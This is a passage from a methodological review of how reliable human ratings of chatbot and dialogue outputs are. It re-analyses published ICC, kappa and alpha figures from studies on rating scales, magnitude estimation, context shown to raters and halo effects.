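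That low figure is the most trustworthy of the three, and the data can still be useful because each argument had about 11 valid answers. Toledo and colleagues split the answers for each of 1,154 arguments into two halves of at least seven, and the two sets of averages correlated at 0.53. For the choices between arguments, they also repeated the whole process, including the removal of workers, on 500 pairs a few months later. The share of workers who preferred each argument correlated at 0.81 between the two rounds. This is much better evidence of reliability than the kappa of 0.42, because each round was filtered separately and neither filter could force the two rounds to match.

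## Experiments on rating scales and task design

Besides screening workers, a team can affect the reliability of ratings by how it asks for them. Researchers can test this by giving separate groups of workers the same responses with different scales or instructions. In one such experiment in 2019, the Likert scale did worst. A 2022 replication did not confirm that result, and some of the findings it seemed to confirm depended on the number of workers in each group.

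### Four ways to rate the same replies

Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, used the ICC to compare four rating methods. They drew 50 conversations from the discussion site Reddit and had three chatbots reply to each. Mechanical Turk workers with the Masters title judged the replies for readability (how easy they were to understand) and coherence (how well they fitted the conversation). Each method had its own group of 40 workers:

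- Likert scale: workers gave each reply a score from 1 to 6.
- Magnitude estimation with a fixed reference: workers saw a reply that a person had written, with a score of 100, and scored the chatbots' replies in proportion to it. A reply half as good would get 50.
- Magnitude estimation with a varying reference: the task was the same, but software calculated a separate score for each human reply.
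- Best-worst scaling: workers put the replies in order from best to worst.

They concluded that magnitude estimation gives more reliable ratings than the other methods. Braggaar, Tomas and colleagues (2022), in *A reproduction study of methods for evaluating dialogue system output*, then ran the experiment again with the same conversations and replies. They recruited 40 to 42 people per method on Prolific, all with English as their first language, and excluded nobody. The consistency ICCs, which ignore differences in severity, were:

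| Method | Readability, 2019 | Readability, repeat | Coherence, 2019 | Coherence, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likert scale | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Magnitude, fixed reference | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Magnitude, varying reference | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Even in 2019, magnitude estimation had a large advantage only with the fixed reference. With the varying reference, it was slightly less reliable than the Likert scale for coherence. In the repeat, the Likert scale was the most reliable method for coherence and came within 0.01 of the best for readability. Braggaar and colleagues judged that five of the eight original findings had replicated:

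| Finding from 2019 | Replicated? |
|---|---|
| Magnitude estimation is more reliable than a Likert scale | No |
| Magnitude estimation is more reliable than best-worst scaling | Yes |
| Faster workers are more reliable with every method except the fixed reference | Yes |
| Slower workers are more reliable with the fixed reference | No |
| Workers who have never evaluated chatbot output are more reliable | Yes |
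| Workers who have never taken part in a chatbot study are more reliable | Yes |
| Automatic scores for readability and coherence correlate weakly with workers' ratings | Yes |
| Readability and coherence ratings correlate strongly under magnitude estimation | No |

The advantage of magnitude estimation over best-worst scaling depends on ignoring differences in how harshly raters score. With the agreement ICC, which takes those differences into account, the advantage disappears in three of the four comparisons in the repeat experiment.

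### What one worker's rating was worth

Neither team specifies whether its ICCs describe one worker's ratings or the average of the whole group, but they almost certainly describe the average. When the researchers split each group into workers who took more and less time than average, both parts had a lower consistency ICC than the whole group, for every method and both qualities, in 2019 and in the repeat. k-rater ICCs should fall in this way because a smaller group's average contains more error. A single-rater ICC for the whole group would usually fall between those of its parts.

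A follow-up experiment supports this reading. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020) reports an ICC of −0.88 for a group of seven workers. A single-rater ICC from seven people can't go much below −1/6 (−0.17), whereas a k-rater ICC has no lower limit. In the repeat, Braggaar and colleagues also found people in every condition whose scores had a zero or negative correlation with the average of everyone else's, which would be very surprising if one person's ratings had a reliability of 0.90.

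Running the Spearman-Brown formula backwards gives the single-rater ICCs, which neither paper reports:

| Method | Readability, 2019 | Readability, repeat | Coherence, 2019 | Coherence, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likert scale | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Magnitude, fixed reference | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Magnitude, varying reference | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

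The 2019 Likert scores for readability took 40 raters to reach an ICC of 0.75. With the usual three ratings per reply, their reliability would have been about 0.18. Even in the repeat, three ratings would have given a reliability of only 0.39.

The same method also gave very different results in the two studies. For readability, the value of one Likert rating more than doubled, while the value of one rating with the fixed reference fell by almost half. In the repeat, the Likert scale and the two kinds of magnitude estimation differed by only 0.03. The change of platform, workers or software therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the scale. Workers in the repeat also took much longer, averaging 58 minutes on the Likert survey compared with 33 in 2019. Because each method had its own workers, a few more careless people in one group could make that method look worse.

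### Speed and experience

The findings about faster and less experienced workers compare k-rater ICCs from groups of different sizes, and this measure favors the larger group even if its members are no better. In the repeat, nine slow Likert raters had an ICC of 0.68 for readability and 33 fast ones had 0.88. The single-rater equivalents are 0.19 and 0.18, so the fast raters' higher ICC came entirely from their greater number.

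Doing the same for the other groups, then averaging over methods and both qualities, gives these single-rater ICCs:

| Workers compared | 2019 | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Slower and faster than average (without the fixed reference) | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.17 and 0.19 |
| Had and had not evaluated chatbot output before | 0.08 and 0.17 | 0.20 and 0.18 |
| Had and had not taken part in a chatbot study before | 0.09 and 0.19 | 0.16 and 0.20 |

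Raters' speed made no difference in 2019 and little in the repeat. The 2019 paper's claim about fast Likert raters was weak even before conversion, because slow Likert raters had a higher ICC for coherence (0.74 compared with 0.66).

The 2019 result for experience still holds. Ratings from newcomers were about twice as reliable as those from experienced workers, and group size can't explain the difference. With the varying reference, for example, the 23 workers who had taken part in a chatbot study had an ICC of 0.60 for readability, compared with 0.84 for the smaller group of 17 who had not. Santhanam and Shaikh suggest that experienced workers bring preconceptions to the task. Another possible explanation is that workers who rushed through many studies were more likely to have done one like this before.

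In the repeat, the effect of having evaluated chatbot output disappears after conversion. The effect had seemed to replicate mainly because only 5 to 10 people per method had that experience, while 32 to 35 did not. A small difference remains for people who had taken part in chatbot studies, but it is too uncertain to justify excluding them.

### Scores that may have become ranks

Ranking removes differences in severity between workers. A worker who ranks three replies must give one first place, one second and one third, so every worker's average rank is 2. Because these averages can't differ, the agreement ICC equals the consistency ICC or is very slightly higher. The 2019 figures for best-worst scaling show this expected pattern.

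Agreement also equals consistency in the 2019 figures for magnitude estimation. This is suspicious because workers who can choose any number from 0 to 999 will almost certainly have different averages, which should make agreement lower than consistency. For readability with the fixed reference, both were 0.95 in 2019, but in the repeat agreement was 0.81 and consistency was 0.89. Braggaar and colleagues examined the original data files and found that the raw magnitude scores had been transformed into what they assumed were ranks. They could not reproduce the transformation or reach the original researchers to ask about it. Ranking is the most likely explanation, although any other step that gave every worker the same average would have a similar effect.

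If the scores did become ranks, the comparison with the Likert scale was unfair. The 2019 agreement ICC for readability was 0.59 with the Likert scale and 0.95 with the fixed reference, but differences in how harshly workers rated could lower only the Likert figure. The consistency ICCs are not fully comparable either, because ranking removes differences in how widely workers spread their scores. It also removes differences in quality between conversations, since three terrible replies get the same ranks as three excellent ones. An ICC for ranks therefore measures whether workers agree on the order of replies within each conversation, not on how good the replies are.

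The 0.95 is also doubtful because the 2019 paper marks it as the only ICC among the main results that is not statistically significant. A consistency ICC of 0.95 requires the mean square for items to be 20 times the residual mean square. With 40 workers and 50 conversations, a ratio of 2 would already be highly significant, so either the significance label or the calculation is wrong.

A more direct test of reliability is whether a second study gives the same replies high scores. Braggaar and colleagues correlated each reply's average score in the two studies:

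| Method | Readability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Likert scale | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Magnitude, fixed reference | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Magnitude, varying reference | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.61 | 0.72 |

The method with the highest ICC for readability in 2019 had the lowest correlation between the two studies, at 0.39. If both studies had measured the same thing, their ICCs of 0.95 and 0.89 would imply a correlation of about 0.92, the square root of their product. Correlating ranks with raw scores may explain part of the gap, but that problem doesn't affect the Likert scale. These correlations are the best evidence in the two studies for choosing a method, and they favor the Likert scale, which had the highest correlation for both qualities.

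### Giving workers a reference

Magnitude estimation gives workers something to compare each reply with, which could make their ratings more alike for good or bad reasons. People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Santhanam and colleagues tested this with 77 Mechanical Turk workers, all using magnitude estimation. Some saw a human reply with a score of 100, and the others saw no reference. In each group, some workers answered both questions on one screen and others answered them on separate screens.

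The reference raised the average score from 59 to 73 when both questions were on one screen, and from 61 to 69 when they were on separate screens. It also made workers more consistent in three of four comparisons. With both questions on one screen, the single-rater ICC, again converted from the published figures, rose from 0.14 to 0.35 for readability and from 0.15 to 0.21 for coherence. On separate screens, it fell from 0.28 to 0.21 for readability and rose from 0.01 to 0.12 for coherence. Each condition had only about 20 people, so the individual figures are rough.

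Santhanam and colleagues could not tell whether the score of 100 or the human reply caused these effects. If the reply did, the greater consistency may be an improvement, because a good example can teach workers what to look for. But workers may also mark down a good reply because it takes the conversation in a different direction from the example. Automatic scores such as BLEU have the same weakness.

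In this experiment, 42 workers preferred magnitude estimation and 35 preferred a Likert scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Scoring outputs together and qualities apart

Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, separated some of the features that magnitude estimation combines. They studied three programs that turn structured data into sentences, a narrower task than conversation. Three workers on CrowdFlower rated each of 100 outputs per program for naturalness, informativeness and overall quality. The study compared a 6-point Likert scale, plain magnitude estimation and RankME, a form of magnitude estimation in which workers scored the three programs' outputs relative to one another.

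When workers rated one quality per task, the ICCs were:

| Quality | Likert scale | Plain magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Plain magnitude estimation differs from a Likert scale in its range of scores and its use of a reference. RankME mainly adds comparison between outputs, so the gain from 0.60 to 0.68 for overall quality is a fair estimate of the effect of comparison. The method hardly mattered for informativeness, where workers could check a sentence against the data.

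These advantages were much less consistent when workers rated all three qualities in one task. The ICC for overall quality was 0.22 or lower with every method, and the Likert scale had the highest ICC for informativeness, at 0.93. A likely problem with combined rating is the halo effect, in which a general impression affects ratings of supposedly separate qualities. The correlation between Likert ratings of naturalness and overall quality was 0.54 when workers rated them together and −0.01 when they rated them apart. However, workers who rated naturalness separately did not see the data behind the sentence, so separating the ratings may not fully explain the lower correlation.

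Later evidence on asking about qualities separately is mixed. In the anchoring experiment, putting readability and coherence on separate screens lowered the single-rater ICC in three of four comparisons. Santhanam and Shaikh found a correlation of 0.79 between readability and coherence with the fixed reference, but it fell to 0.06 in the repeat, although the questions had not changed. A team can check for a halo effect in a pilot by correlating the ratings, but a high correlation may also mean that responses that are good on one quality are also good on the other.

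Novikova and colleagues found no method that separated the programs best on every quality. Only RankME clearly ordered all three by overall quality, but plain magnitude estimation did so for informativeness and RankME did not. They also reduced the RankME scores to wins, losses and ties and fed them to TrueSkill, an algorithm that ranks competitors from match results. It gave the same rankings as the full scores. The size of the scores therefore did not change the final ranking of these programs, though it could still show a team how far apart they are.

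### Changing the range of the scale

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, varied only the range of the rating scale. Twelve graduate students scored 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The items came from six collections, including MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots. Each student rated every item on all three scales, in random order, so differences between groups of people could not affect the comparison. Students could give fractional scores, so even the 0-to-5 scale allowed fine distinctions.

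The agreement ICCs for the average of all 12 students were 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953, which convert to single-rater values of 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63. The dip for the 0–10 scale came mostly from the six men, whose ICC fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836, while the ICC for the six women stayed at about 0.93. With so few people, one or two who used the 0–10 scale oddly could have caused the drop.

The range had a larger effect on agreement between people and LLM judges. When Li and colleagues compared the students' average scores with those of six models, the ICC was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on the 0–10 scale and 0.840 on the 0–100 scale. But on MT-Bench, the collection closest to ordinary chatbot use, the 0–10 scale had the highest ICC, at 0.570, compared with 0.517 for the 0–5 scale. Because each collection supplied only 25 items, neither result is a strong reason to prefer one range.

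The students were much more reliable than the crowdworkers in the earlier experiments. Their single-rater ICC was about 0.43 on the 0–5 scale for MT-Bench, while the crowdworkers' was at most 0.27 on the Likert scale for Reddit replies. The different items may explain part of this gap, and graduate students are not typical crowdworkers.

### One chatbot at a time or two

Smith and colleagues compared five evaluation methods on chatbots from the BlenderBot family. In two methods, workers talked to one chatbot and rated it either after each reply or at the end of the conversation. In the other three, workers compared two chatbots by choosing the better reply at every turn of a live conversation, by reading two finished conversations between a person and a chatbot, or by reading two "self-chats" in which each chatbot had talked to itself.

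The researchers set a large BlenderBot model against three alternatives: the same model without a minimum reply length, a model with one-thirtieth as many parameters, and a model of the same size with no training on dialogue datasets. When they asked which chatbot workers would prefer for a long conversation, the large model's win rates were:

| Method | Against shorter replies | Against the smaller model | Against no dialogue training |
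|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing at each turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Comparing finished conversations | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Comparing self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Rating one chatbot at each turn | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Rating one chatbot at the end | 58% | 60% | 71% |

Choosing at each turn worked best for identifying the model without dialogue training, perhaps because the person who has just asked a question is best placed to notice a reply that makes no sense. Rating one chatbot at a time worked slightly better for telling the large and small models apart.

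Smith and colleagues treat a higher win rate as a sign of a more sensitive method, because they expected the large model to be better. That assumption is doubtful when the chatbots differ in reply length. When workers saw the chatbots side by side, most preferred the one with longer replies, but when they rated each chatbot separately, they barely distinguished between them. Chatbot users normally see one reply at a time, so the side-by-side comparison may have revealed a real weakness in the shorter replies or made workers care about a difference they would not otherwise have noticed.

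Choosing at each turn can also magnify trivial differences. On the first turn, the large model beat the small one only 26 percent of the time, apparently because it was less likely to begin with "Hi" or "Hello". The researchers left this turn out of the win rates in the table and counted the model that won most of the remaining turns as the winner of the conversation. This made the large model's lead clearer in most comparisons but the results less stable. Across 45-minute blocks of work, the standard deviation of the win rate against the small model rose from 8 to 24 percentage points.

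Rating one chatbot at a time takes less work than comparing pairs, particularly when there are many chatbots. Choosing at each turn took about 5.7 hours of work for one pair of chatbots and one question. Rating took about 4.4 hours per chatbot and covered the researchers' three questions, both at each turn and at the end. Rating four chatbots would therefore take about 18 hours, while choosing at each turn for all six pairs and three questions would take just over 100, though the results would not be equally precise. The ratings taken at the end varied more between blocks than choices between finished self-chats did, with standard deviations of 14 to 16 points compared with 6 to 9.

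### How much of the conversation to show

Workers who rate a reply from someone else's conversation need to know what came before it, but reading all of it takes time. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) tested how much of it workers need. They recruited 78 Mechanical Turk workers to rate replies from 40 conversations in which one person recommended movies to another. Three workers judged whether each reply was relevant, on a yes-or-no scale. In a separate task, workers rated how useful the reply was on a three-point scale, and they also saw what the user said next.

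The researchers first varied how much of the earlier conversation workers saw. They then tried replacing it with a short substitute, either copied from the conversation by a simple rule or written by the language model GPT-4. Agreement between workers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was:

| What workers saw of the earlier conversation | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
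| Part of it | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All of it | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's original request, copied | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| The user's request in GPT-4's words | 0.51 | 0.53 |

With only 40 replies, each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so most of the differences between neighboring rows could be noise. The rise in agreement about relevance as workers saw more of the conversation is plausible, because they can't tell whether a movie suits someone without knowing what that person asked for. Siro and colleagues suggest that the full conversation made usefulness harder to judge because it sometimes conflicted with the user's next message. For example, a user might say they planned to watch a movie after saying earlier that they had already seen it.

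Context also changed the ratings. Workers who saw none of the earlier conversation rated more replies as relevant and useful, apparently because they had no evidence against them. Only 15 percent of the usefulness labels were the same with no context as with full context, whereas a third would have matched if workers in one condition had chosen labels at random. Yet workers without context agreed with one another slightly more than workers who had read all of the earlier conversation, so a team that chose its task design by agreement alone could pick one in which workers miss the chatbot's mistakes.

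Showing workers the user's original request gave the highest agreement for both qualities and required them to read only one extra message. This suits conversations in which the user wants the same thing throughout, as users usually did in these conversations. It would work badly if a user asked for a comedy and then decided on a documentary, because workers would judge the later replies against a request that no longer applied.

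## Reliability measured in recent collections of dialogue ratings

The experiments on scales and task design used small sets of replies. Larger collections from the past few years give a better idea of how reliable ordinary ratings of conversations are and which qualities raters agree on. In the most detailed of them, a single Prolific worker's rating had a reliability of 0.12 to 0.30, depending on the quality being rated.

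### Eighteen ratings of every conversation

To estimate whether users would be satisfied with a chatbot, researchers often show finished transcripts to outside raters, because this is cheaper than recruiting users. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of User-Centric Evaluation of Conversational Recommender Systems*, tested whether such raters agree with one another. They sampled 200 dialogues from ReDial, a collection of more than 10,000 conversations in which one person recommends movies to another. The raters therefore used a questionnaire designed for chatbots to judge a human recommender.

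The researchers recruited 124 native English speakers on Prolific in December 2025 and January 2026, and asked them to answer from the point of view of the person looking for a movie. Each worker read nine dialogues drawn at random from the 200 and one dialogue of known low quality, and rated each on 18 qualities from 1 to 5. Workers earned £3.75, or about £9 an hour, which implies 25 minutes for the whole task. That is two and a half minutes to read and rate each dialogue, or about eight seconds per rating.

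Two attention checks among the 18 qualities told workers which answer to select. The researchers also looked for workers who failed to distinguish the bad dialogue from the others, and for unrealistic completion times. They removed seven submissions. The other 117 workers each rated nine dialogues, producing the study's 1,053 annotations, and every dialogue had five to eight raters. About 6 percent of workers failed, compared with 30 to 44 percent in Ji and colleagues' experiments on Mechanical Turk. The tests differed, and Ji and colleagues also paid much less.

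| Quality | One rater | Average of about five | Ordinal alpha | One-way ICC(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Usefulness | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Understanding | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Ease of use | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Trust | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Attentiveness | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
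| Adaptability | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Intention to use | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Transparency | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Intention to purchase | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Response quality | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| User control | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Novelty | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Explainability | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Interaction adequacy | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
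| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

When ratings are averaged over about five raters per dialogue, 15 of the 18 reliabilities are moderate by Koo and Li's guidelines and three are poor. The single-rater reliabilities each have a standard error of roughly 0.03, so the order of qualities with similar values means little. The gap between accuracy and humanness is too large to be explained by this error. Reaching a reliability of 0.75 takes 22 raters per dialogue for humanness, compared with 7 for accuracy.

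Müller and colleagues conclude that nobody should treat one person's rating as the truth, and the figures support this. They add that an LLM judge that agrees with single human ratings is probably overfitting to noise. That could happen if the judge had been trained on those ratings. Otherwise it cannot predict one worker's random errors, which only lower its correlation with human ratings.

### Why the one-way ICCs came out as zero

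The values for one rater and for the average come from a crossed model, which estimates separate variances for dialogues, raters and the remainder. Müller and colleagues also fitted a one-way model, which gave an ICC(1) of zero for every quality except transparency. They attribute the zeros to some workers rating more strictly than others. In their account, this variation hid the differences between dialogues in the one-way model, and the crossed model removed it.

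The formulas don't support this, because the crossed coefficient has V(rater) in its denominator. That makes it ICC(A,1), which counts rater severity as error, as the one-way form does. A coefficient that excluded severity would be ICC(C,1), which the paper doesn't report. If workers get their dialogues at random, ICC(1) and ICC(A,1) should be nearly equal, as they were in ten Hove and colleagues' simulations of incomplete designs.

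The one-way formula subtracts too much from the item variance when items share raters, as in the 1979 table. But in this study two dialogues shared only about 0.2 raters on average, so the excess is about 0.008 × V(rater). For accuracy, V(rater) can't be more than 70 percent of the total variance, because dialogues account for the other 30 percent. At that limit, the one-way ICC would fall only from 0.30 to about 0.296. For the ICC to reach zero, V(rater) would have to be about 130 times the dialogue variance, but in the crossed results it is at most 2.3 times for accuracy and 7.3 times for humanness.

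Ordinal alpha is also inconsistent with the zeros. Differences in workers' severity count as error in alpha, although Müller and colleagues treat it as a measure of whether workers put the dialogues in the same order, regardless of severity. The interval version of alpha is almost equal to ICC(1) in a study of this size, and the ordinal version usually differs little from the interval version on a five-point scale. Here ordinal alpha is within 0.03 of the crossed coefficient for all 18 qualities.

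Chance is also an unlikely explanation for the ICCs of zero, since the study had 80 percent power to detect an ICC as low as 0.06, according to its power analysis. A sparse design doesn't force the one-way ICC to zero either. In *German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough* (2026), each rater saw only 20 of 1,300 political texts, and the one-way ICCs were 0.14 and 0.16 for a single rater and 0.62 and 0.65 for averages across raters. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), each participant rated 30 randomly chosen descriptions of emotional situations, and the one-way ICC for an average of 3.7 raters was 0.44.

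A more likely cause is that the estimation failed. The researchers fitted both models by restricted maximum likelihood, which searches for the best-fitting variances but can get stuck at zero even when another value fits better. This would also explain why transparency came out at 0.22 in both models, since the search would have worked for that quality. Müller and colleagues instead suggest that raters hardly differed in severity on transparency, but that would mean the same people differed overwhelmingly in severity on the other 17 qualities.

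This diagnosis is an inference from the published figures, and Müller and colleagues don't propose it. They link to their analysis code, but calculating ICC(1) from mean squares would be a simpler check because it involves no search. The crossed results are probably sound, since alpha agrees with them. The advice about one-way ICCs is more doubtful. Müller and colleagues warn researchers not to interpret a value of zero as a lack of real differences between dialogues, but a zero would usually indicate just that if raters are randomly assigned and the calculation works.

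When a few people rate everything, differences in their severity can have the effect that Müller and colleagues describe. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health. For ratings of how well the responses handled boundaries and ethical disclaimers, ICC(A,1) was 0.087 and alpha was −0.203. If all three experts rated every response, large differences in severity could produce that gap, because the excess would be V(rater) / 3.

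### One impression behind many ratings

Müller and colleagues next asked whether the 18 ratings measured 18 different things. They averaged the scores for each dialogue, correlated the qualities across the 200 dialogues, and grouped those that correlated most closely. Thirteen qualities fell into three groups:

- satisfaction, trust, intention to use and intention to purchase
- user control, adaptability and attentiveness
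- accuracy, response quality, understanding, ease of use, usefulness and transparency

The groups were also related to one another. The other five qualities (humanness, rapport, interaction adequacy, novelty and explainability) correlated much more weakly with the rest, and none of them belonged to a group.

The researchers attribute this pattern to a halo effect, in which workers answer most of the questions from a general impression of the conversation. Workers can hardly avoid this on some questions. A short chat about movies contains little evidence of whether the person would buy anything, so a worker can only guess from how the conversation went. Having eight seconds per rating probably makes the effect stronger.

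Ratings of different qualities can correlate highly without a halo effect, because a recommender who suggests suitable movies will also tend to satisfy the other person. A better test would compare one worker's rating of accuracy with a different worker's rating of satisfaction for the same dialogue. One worker's impression can't influence another's ratings, so if these ratings correlate much less than two ratings by the same worker, halo effects or differences in severity must explain the gap. Subtracting each worker's average for each quality first would remove most of the effect of severity.

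The published reliabilities also allow a rougher test. The average ratings for accuracy and satisfaction both have a reliability of 0.69. If workers' errors on the two qualities were unrelated, these averages should correlate at no more than √(0.69 × 0.69), or 0.69, even if accuracy and satisfaction were the same thing. A clearly higher correlation would show that errors had spread from one quality to the other.

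The same calculation casts some doubt on whether the five qualities that stood alone are independent. They are also the five least reliable, although novelty ties with two others. The highest expected correlation between humanness and satisfaction is √(0.41 × 0.69), or 0.53, so noise alone would make humanness look more separate than it is.

Ratings from other studies show similar overlap. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) analyzed user ratings of 776 conversations with seven models. Ratings of response quality and task effectiveness correlated at 0.79, and each correlated at nearly 0.78 with overall satisfaction. Naturalness correlated less strongly with satisfaction, at 0.67. Averaging the ratings for each model raised the correlation with satisfaction to 0.98 for quality and 0.95 for naturalness. With only seven models, these higher correlations may just mean that the better models were better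 at everything. The overlap was smaller in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), where 874 ratings of overall quality correlated at 0.66 with interestingness, 0.57 with keeping to the context and 0.50 with naturalness.

When qualities overlap this much, a long questionnaire can make the evidence look stronger than it is. A chatbot that beats another on all 13 of the grouped qualities may in effect have won only one comparison. If the 13 qualities all correlated at 0.8, their average would have 82 percent of the variance of a single quality, since (1 + 12 × 0.8) / 13 is 0.82, compared with 8 percent if they were independent. Adding questions is also a poor substitute for adding workers, because each worker's general impression affects all of their answers.

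Müller and colleagues recommend rating transcripts on a small core of stable qualities, such as satisfaction and usefulness. This is sensible for a team that wants an overall score, since it could spend the time saved on more raters. But a team trying to make its chatbot warmer would be wrong to drop rapport, even though it is one of the hardest qualities to rate, because the team would then have no measure of its goal.

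### Comparing different collections

Several other collections report reliability for ratings of conversations, though not all of them used crowdworkers. In *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access*, Joko (2026) had 109 Prolific workers rate 467 conversations between people and nine recommender systems. In *PsyAgent*, Meng and Chen (2026) had three raters judge each dialogue in which a language model played a character with a given personality. In *Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES)*, Irfan, Miniota and colleagues (2024) had three doctoral researchers watch older adults talking with a robot and rate the adults' enjoyment. *Multimodal Rapport Estimation in Real-World HRI* (2026) used three annotators to rate rapport in conversations with robots. In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) had ten graduate students play users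 with different levels of knowledge and rate a chatbot's answers.

| Study | Raters | Scale | Coefficient | Published value | For one rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | About five Prolific workers per dialogue | 1 to 5 | ICC(A,k) | 0.41 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.30 |
| Joko | Three Prolific workers per task | Two to five points | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.436 on average | 0.23 to 0.61 |
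| Meng and Chen | Three per dialogue | 1 to 7 | ICC(A,3) | 0.56 to 0.61 for personality traits, 0.60 to 0.65 for other qualities | 0.30 to 0.38 |
| Irfan and colleagues | Three doctoral researchers | 1 to 5 | ICC(A,3) | 0.72 (interval 0.47 to 0.87) | 0.47 |
| *Multimodal Rapport Estimation in Real-World HRI* | Three annotators | Several questions combined | ICC(A,3) | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Cao and Huang | Ten graduate students | 1 to 5 | Gwet's AC2 | 0.52 to 0.87 | Not convertible |

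The published values are hard to compare because some describe one rater and others an average. Müller and colleagues' 0.69 for accuracy describes the average of about five people, while Joko's 0.436 describes one. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an average of three of Joko's raters would have a reliability of about 0.70. The same problem can arise within a single paper. Meng and Chen report an alpha of 0.52 for which of two dialogues raters preferred, and ICCs of 0.56 to 0.65 for their ratings. The alpha describes one rater and corresponds to about 0.76 for three, so the preferences may not be less reliable than the ratings.

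Cao and Huang's values can't be converted because Gwet's AC2 corrects for chance agreement differently. When nearly all the scores are the same, AC2 can be very high, while an ICC tends to be low. Suppose two workers both give a 4 to 90 of 100 responses. On the other ten, one gives a 4 and the other a 5, with each worker giving the 5 half the time. With the standard ordinal weights for a five-point scale, AC2 is about 0.99, while the ICC is about −0.05. This difference is likely to matter for Cao and Huang's study, where the main chatbot's average scores were all between 4.35 and 4.74 out of 5. Their mean AC2 of 0.72 shows that the students gave similar scores, but not that they could tell a better answer from a slightly worse one.

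*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports an ICC(3,1) of 0.49 to 0.55 for language model responses rated by rotating groups of three evaluators. The researchers chose this consistency form because different excerpts had different evaluators, but that is a reason to avoid it, since differences in severity cancel out only when the same people rate everything. The values may still be usable. If the researchers entered the evaluators as first, second and third, each column would mix several people, and the formula could remove little of the difference in their severity, so the reported ICC(3,1) would be close to an ICC(1).

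Differences between the conversations are harder to allow for. Joko compares the average alpha of 0.436 with 0.327 for the same seven qualities in an older collection, AB-ReDial (although the seven values in Joko's table average 0.313), and concludes that the new ratings are of higher quality. The new workers had more guidance. They had to pass a quiz on the definitions and rate every response before rating the whole conversation, and their answers were checked against experts' in hidden tests. But workers failed these tests only if they agreed with the experts less than 30 percent of the time, and random clicking on a three-point scale would produce an exact match about a third of the time.

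The conversations also differ, since AB-ReDial's are between people and Joko's are with chatbots deliberately included to vary in quality. If the raters' errors were the same size in both collections, 60 to 70 percent more variance between conversations would be enough to explain the higher alpha. Müller and colleagues' results make this explanation more plausible, because their dialogues came from the same source as AB-ReDial's. Alpha was 0.28 for satisfaction in their study and 0.32 for overall impression in AB-ReDial, but 0.57 for overall impression in Joko's collection. Having the same workers rate both kinds of conversation with the same instructions would show how much the new interface helped.

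The raters also differed between studies. In Irfan and colleagues' study, three researchers discussed example videos for four hours before independently rating 25 conversations. Their single-rater ICC of 0.47 is higher than any in Müller and colleagues' study, but its 95 percent interval is wide, from 0.23 to 0.69, because they rated so few conversations. Training, watching videos and a wider range of conversations could each have raised the ICC.

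One of the three researchers disagreed with the other two, and excluding that person's ratings raised the single-rater ICC from 0.47 to 0.74. Irfan and colleagues describe this researcher as substantially more positive, but the three researchers' average ratings were 3.31, 3.12 and 3.11. The reported F statistic implies a consistency ICC of about 0.49, barely above the agreement ICC, so differences in average rating explain little of the disagreement. This researcher must have disagreed with the others about which conversations were enjoyable. Because Irfan and colleagues identified this person by looking at the ratings, the 0.74 doesn't predict how well two new raters would agree.

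### Which qualities raters agree on

Comparisons between qualities are safer within a study, where the same people rated the same conversations. In the two Prolific collections, workers agreed most about whether the recommender did its job. Accuracy, satisfaction and usefulness came first in Müller and colleagues' study. Joko's alphas were:

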